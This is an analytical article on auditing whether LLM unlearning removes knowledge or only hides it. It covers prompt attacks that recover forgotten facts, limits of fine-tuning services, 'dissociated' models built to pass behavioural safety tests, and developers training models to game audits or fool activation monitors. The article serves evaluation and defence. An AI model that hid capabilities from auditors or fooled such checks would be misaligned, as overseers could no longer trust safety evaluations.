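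Some behaviour fits none of the categories well. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and the model got all of them right. When they added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce the model's attention to the correct option, and weakening that one feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. The model stops carrying one piece of information from one part of the text to another. This isn't removal, because the capability is intact, but the obstacle isn't at the output either, and the question as a whole doesn't end up in a strange internal state. The definition of suppression could be widened to cover this case by changing "at or near the output" to "anywhere after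 the model has the information", but it would then also cover part of what rerouting now describes.

Two interventions can also belong to one category without sharing a mechanism. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, the informal comparison of six unlearned versions of Llama 3, found that the base model refused 98 per cent of a set of harmful prompts. The version trained to say "I don't know" about hazardous topics refused none of them before any editing, so training the model to give one kind of non-answer had removed another.

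### Internal measures as ground truth

Internal inspection and relearning mostly agree on whether knowledge from pretraining survives unlearning. Shone and Dunlap find that most unlearning methods hide this knowledge and that fine-tuning brings it back. The two kinds of evidence agree less about how it is hidden. Harmless fine-tuning restores the knowledge in models from both of Shone and Dunlap's families, so nobody could have discovered the families from those recovery scores.

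Internal measures also give conflicting results, even on the same network. Besides the probe, Gao and colleagues used a simpler test that assigns each image to the class whose average features are closest to its own. The table gives the accuracy of both on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class.

| Network | Linear probe | Closest class average |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 47.1% |
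| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 55.3% |

The probe detected less information about the class after either method than in a network never taught the class, but the closest-average test detected more. Both tests used the same features of the same networks, so the conclusion depends on which test the researcher runs. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, moving the restoration from layer 9 to layer 10 changed SCRUB's result for gas pumps from 0.5 to 95.9 per cent. In Kaleem's models, relearning revealed information that probes had missed.

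No single internal measure is reliable enough to be the ground truth for a response test. The only dependable labels come from how someone built a model, such as Kaleem's frozen lower layers or a run with filtered data. The neuron comparison could be tested against the same kind of label. Kaleem's suppressed anchors start from a copy of the present anchor, so each neuron has an earlier version, and the comparison should find every change in the layers that Kaleem trained. Nobody has yet deliberately built a model that has lost half of each fact and has the rest suppressed, so it is unknown whether the comparison would describe one correctly.

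## Auditing without weights and how verdicts go wrong

Most experiments that distinguished hidden knowledge from missing knowledge used the model's weights, a reference model that was never taught the knowledge, or both. An outside auditor of a commercial model usually has neither. They can vary the prompts, read output probabilities if the provider offers them, and sometimes pay to fine-tune the model through the provider's service.

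### What prompts can recover

Unlearning can block a fact in one wording and leave it available in another. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a model trained on Hindi questions in Latin script to forget which genre a fictitious author writes in. The likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 in that script, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 in Hindi's own script. Smaller changes in wording also matter. After unlearning, the likelihood of the right answer was 0.827 for one version of an English question and 0.621 for another.

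Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested how much an auditor can recover with prompts alone. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about *TOFU*'s 200 fictitious authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these methods work through the prompt and don't change the weights. Both did badly in the ordinary tests once there were 10 or 20 authors to forget, so the researchers attacked only the other four. Microsoft Research presented the study in November 2026 as *Forgotten, or just hidden?*.

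A second language model wrote the attacks, using devices such as role-play, appeals to authority and hypothetical framings, and rewrote those that failed. A judge model then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The attacks covered 40 questions about two authors, with each question asked in eight ways. AltPO, in the table, is similar to NPO but also rewards a plausible alternative answer.

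| Method | Forget quality, ordinary test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |

Three of the methods have nearly perfect forget scores. Forget quality is the p-value of *TOFU*'s statistical test, so 0.999 means that the test found no difference from a retrained model, not that 99.9 per cent of the knowledge has gone. With 40 questions, the test can miss large differences. It also compares the probabilities of prepared answers and doesn't score the text the model writes. The plainest attacks, which did little more than ask for a full factual answer, succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of the time. Much of the gap between the forget scores and the attack results may therefore come from the different scoring methods rather than from clever prompts.

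The attack rates are also hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues didn't attack a model that had never learned about the authors. Such a model would also invent plausible answers, and the judge sometimes accepted invented ones. One reply changed a florist and a game developer into an architect and a journalist but still scored 0.739. Some true answers are easy to guess, such as Kuwait City for the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. Three of the ten came from the RMU model, which had the highest attack rate, and none of those three contained a forgotten fact that the question hadn't suggested.

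Guessing can't explain all of the results, though, because the NPO and AltPO models reproduced long reference answers almost word for word, including one author's invented Prix Goncourt. At least some of the facts were therefore not removed, but the attack rate isn't an estimate of how many.

Translating the questions into seven languages produced only 33 apparent leaks in 1,116 replies. The scoring may have contributed to the low count, because it counted words shared with a reference answer. If the references were in English, a correct reply in Arabic script would have scored close to zero. Either way, a few translated questions that fail to recover the information are weak evidence that it was removed, since a change of script can make so much difference.

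### How fine-tuning services distort the curve

Fine-tuning gives an auditor much better evidence, but access to fine-tuning is shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new jobs. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only three models, all from the GPT-4.1 family. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists more models, but several are open models that an auditor could download anyway, and GPT-5 is available only in a private preview.

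Providers also restrict the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, which fails the job if the data exceed thresholds that customers can't change. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, customers complain that the service rejects files they consider harmless without explanation. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can still describe a weapon may have to train it on harmless text on related topics instead. A flat curve might then mean only that the permitted perturbation was too weak.

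Both companies test the model again after training. OpenAI checks 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers fail in any of them. The auditor's measurements then stop just as the unwanted behaviour returns, so analysing only the versions that passed will underestimate the recovery. A block is still a crude measurement, because OpenAI tells the customer which categories failed, but it can't show whether the model regained lost knowledge or merely stopped refusing.

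Microsoft's service trains only low-rank adapters, which barely weakened Qwen's refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments even though full fine-tuning broke them.

Customers can't see all the training settings either. Microsoft sets the learning rate as a multiple of the pretraining rate, but its guide doesn't give the pretraining rate. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* also describes a multiplier, with a default of 1. An auditor can double the learning rate but can't reproduce it on their own machine, so they have to train any reference model through the same service.

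Default settings can also change the test without warning. Microsoft can set the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step, to 0.2 per cent of the dataset. That gives batches of 2 for 1,000 examples and 20 for 10,000, so one pass through the data takes 500 steps either way. An auditor comparing the two amounts of data therefore has to set the same batch size by hand for both.

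Auditors probably lose the most information from missing checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training. OpenAI and Microsoft save one after each pass through the data and keep the last three. If a behaviour returns within the first twenty examples, every saved version may show it fully recovered. Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* describes about one checkpoint per pass for short jobs and about ten in total for longer ones. Microsoft also lets customers pause a job on an OpenAI model, which creates an extra checkpoint.

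An auditor can get earlier points by running separate jobs on 10 (OpenAI's minimum), 20 and 40 examples. These points may not match the early part of a longer run, because training software often changes the learning rate during a job.

A provider could also mix its own safety examples into customers' data. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention this practice. If a provider did it without telling customers, the job would strengthen the block while the auditor was trying to weaken it. Ten refusals were enough to restore refusal in Guo and colleagues' models, so even a small addition could flatten a curve. An auditor can partly check for this by training an open model both locally and through the service, then comparing the results.

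### The audit gap

Testing with prompts can miss large differences between models. To show this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) took three small chat models that refuse harmful requests and trained a "dissociated" version of each. The dissociated versions refuse in normal use but comply when the researchers add one fixed vector to the activations at a middle layer.

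The training rewarded the model for refusing under normal conditions and for complying when the vector was added. It also kept ordinary answers close to the original model's and moved the middle-layer activations on harmful prompts towards those of an openly harmful model. Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that passive tests can certify and the weakness that an intervention reveals.

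They then fine-tuned the original and dissociated models on harmful answers, four examples per step, and tested them every five steps.

| Model | Complies with direct harmful requests: original / dissociated | Steps until 80% compliance: original / dissociated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% / 0% | 10 / 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% / 0% | 16.7 / 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% / 5% | 25 / 5 |

The dissociated models look at least as safe as the originals until training begins. Standard jailbreaks showed no consistent difference. A probe trained on the original model's activations also rated the two versions alike, so reading activations without disturbing them wasn't enough to tell them apart. But training on 20 harmful examples broke every dissociated model, while the originals took 40 to 100. The result was the same with harmful data from a source the researchers hadn't used to build the models.

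This experiment compares a strong block with a weak one. The original models can also produce harmful answers, so neither version is an example of removal. But as in the experiments with English and Korean, models that looked alike in ordinary tests responded differently to training.

Jiang and colleagues don't suggest that such models are common. They tested four released models with safety training and found no large weakness of this kind, though Qwen2.5-7B showed a small one. They classify their audit as white-box because several of its tests change activations. The fine-tuning test would need only a service that accepted harmful training data, but providers try to block such data.

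### Resistance that looks like removal

A fine-tuning test can also make a model look better than it is. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks have little effect. The objective rewards slow relearning, which a model can achieve without losing the information. The neuron comparisons that 新智元 describes suggest that TAR models keep the information and block the answer near the output. An auditor who judged by relearning speed could therefore mistake this suppression for removal.

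Such resistance may not withstand a different attack. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat protections that had seemed durable. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* discusses Deeb and Roger's held-out test and acknowledges that good resistance to fine-tuning would make the test much harder to apply. It argues that attackers could break all existing methods, so the tester should search for the best attack instead of relying on one standard run.

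Relearning more slowly than the never-taught reference is a useful warning sign because lost information alone can't explain it. When this happens, low recovery no longer supports a verdict of removal. The sign would not appear if a developer had adjusted the model's resistance to relearning to match the reference.

The opposite mistake is to report that knowledge survived in a model that has lost it. This can happen because the test taught the answers, related knowledge helped, or the training repaired general damage. These errors are easier to prevent than those caused by resistance, because a matched reference with independent held-out facts exposes most of them. Feng and colleagues also found that results vary greatly from task to task, so one test may not be enough.

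### Training against the audit

A developer who knows the procedure could train the model to pass it. The held-out test would be simple to simulate. In each round, the developer would fine-tune a copy on a random half of the forgotten facts, measure how many of the other facts return, and adjust the original model to reduce that number.

In the gate-and-content model, suppressed facts could look exactly like deleted ones to an auditor. If every fact had its own nearly shut gate, with its content intact, training on one fact would open only that fact's gate. The auditor would see the same two curves as after real deletion, whichever facts they trained on. It is unclear whether anyone could install thousands of separate gates in a real network without damaging it, but the example shows that even a perfect score on the held-out test doesn't prove removal.

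Other perturbations might still expose such a model. A new wording could bypass the gates, or the gates could weaken when the weights are rounded. The auditor should therefore choose the data, settings and types of perturbation after the developer has submitted the final model, so the developer can't know them in advance. This helps less if the developer also runs the fine-tuning service, because it can see the auditor's files and could train a different model from the one requested. Access to activations doesn't solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to fool monitors that read their activations.

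### A protocol

No study has validated a complete audit of this kind. The steps below combine the parts that worked in separate experiments.

1. The developer specifies what it removed and from which stage of training. The auditor writes down the tests and the rules for each verdict before seeing any results.
2. The auditor chooses facts that don't help a model guess one another and discards questions that models can answer from the wording alone. They randomly assign half the facts to relearning and hold out the rest, with at least a few hundred held out. They also prepare retained facts and newly invented ones.
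3. The developer supplies a never-taught reference, preferably from several training runs, and the model as it was before the intervention. It also supplies a version in which it has deliberately suppressed the facts, so that the auditor can check whether the tests would detect hidden knowledge. Without a reference, the invented facts can show how much improvement comes from better guessing, but not how much comes from related knowledge.
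4. The auditor questions all the models in several wordings, languages and scripts, and samples several replies to each question. If output probabilities are available, they also check whether the forgotten answers have become less probable than in the reference.
5. The auditor fine-tunes a fresh copy of each model on the relearning facts, with identical settings and through the same service. They try several learning rates and random seeds, and measure the trained facts, the held-out facts and general ability at as many points as possible.
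6. The auditor repeats the test with different kinds of perturbation, again on fresh copies. These could include harmless text near the topic, text far from it, a quantized version, and weight noise if the developer agrees to add it. As the rank theorem suggests, a new kind of test can separate explanations that a stronger version of the old one can't.
7. The auditor reports a verdict, along with the smallest amount of surviving knowledge that the tests could have detected.

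| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The model gives forgotten answers, or recovers held-out ones, clearly more often than the reference | Information survives, mechanism unknown |
| Information survives, and the responses match those of models with one known mechanism but not the others | Information survives, probably by that mechanism |
| Trained and held-out facts both behave as in the reference, and the same tests detect the suppressed version | Consistent with removal, within a stated margin |
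| Held-out facts stay low, but trained facts return more slowly than in the reference | Resistant to training, cannot tell whether information survives |
| The margins are wide, the model is badly damaged, the provider blocked key tests, or no suitable reference exists | Cannot tell |

For now, few auditors could justify naming a mechanism. They would need suppressed and rerouted models built from the same starting point as the model under audit, and evidence that the two kinds respond differently to the same tests. A verdict of removal also assumes that the developer hasn't trained the model to imitate the reference.

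### A hypothetical audit

This case and its numbers are invented. A hospital fine-tunes a public model on patient records to answer questions about bookings. Later, 400 patients withdraw their consent, and the hospital trains the model to forget them. The hospital had assigned every patient to one of ten clinics at random, so guessing a patient's clinic is right 10 per cent of the time. As a reference, the hospital fine-tunes the same public model without those 400 patients' records. The auditor trains copies of both models on 200 of the patients and holds out the other 200.

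| Share of clinics named correctly | Original | Never-taught reference | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients, before any test | 96% | 10.5% | 9% |
| Trained patients, after one pass | 98% | 70% | 55% |
| Held-out patients, after three passes | 97% | 12% | 31% |
| Held-out patients, after unrelated training | 96% | 11% | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model appears to reveal no more about the trained patients than the reference does. It also relearns them more slowly than the reference does, so an auditor who looked only at speed might conclude that the unlearning was unusually thorough.

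The held-out patients contradict this. After three passes, the unlearned model scores 19 percentage points above the reference. With 200 patients per model, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31\times0.69}{200}+\frac{0.12\times0.88}{200}}\approx0.040 ,$$

so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 27 points. That interval doesn't include differences between training runs, so the auditor repeats the test with two more random seeds and finds gaps of 16 and 22 points. The training data contained nothing about the held-out patients, so the information must have survived.

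The model has regained 19 of the 85 points that separate the reference from the original, or about 22 per cent. This figure may understate the share of facts that survived, because a better attack might recover more. The unrelated training doesn't help to identify the mechanism, because its 3-point gap has an interval from about −3 to 9, which fits either a small recovery or none. The verdict is that information survives by an unknown mechanism.

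Suppose the unlearned model had scored 13 per cent on the held-out patients instead of 31. The gap would be 1 point, with an interval from about −5 to 7.5, so at most about 9 per cent of the original's advantage would have returned under this attack. That would be encouraging, but the model still relearned the trained patients more slowly than the reference, so the auditor couldn't tell whether unlearning had removed the information or made the model resist relearning it.

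The reference could also reverse the original verdict. If the hospital had assigned clinics by postcode, and the questions included the postcode, any model could learn the rule from the 200 training patients, and the reference might score 28 per cent. The unlearned model's 31 per cent would then be only 3 points higher, give or take 9, which would no longer show that any knowledge had survived. An auditor without a reference would have seen the score rise from 9 to 31 per cent and reported hidden knowledge.

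### Should auditors get the weights?

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need to do more than prompt a model and read its replies. Access to weights, activations and gradients would let them run stronger attacks, study how the model works, and fine-tune it themselves. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about the model's development, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

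The problems with fine-tuning services support this argument. With the weights, an auditor could train on any data, choose the learning rate and save the model after every step. They would also know which model they were testing.

Developers may refuse to give auditors the weights because the weights and training methods are trade secrets, and because every extra copy of the weights is another opportunity for theft. A developer can't recall a stolen model. If an intervention only suppressed dangerous knowledge, a thief could restore it by fine-tuning, so security matters most in the cases an audit is meant to find.

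Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against theft. For example, auditors could submit their tests through a restricted interface, work on the developer's premises, or accept strict confidentiality terms. These safeguards reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. An auditor using a restricted interface also relies on the developer to run the requested test on the right model.

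Access to the weights wouldn't settle a claim of removal either. Internal measures often disagree, and the probe in Jiang and colleagues' experiment missed the weakness it was meant to detect. An auditor with the weights still needs a reference model that was never taught what was supposedly removed. If a developer will grant only limited access, providing such a reference and letting the auditor fine-tune without restriction on the developer's machines would probably be more useful than handing over the weights without a reference. For knowledge from pretraining, the reference might have to be a smaller model trained by the same recipe, and the auditor would then have to assume that the results carry over to the larger one.
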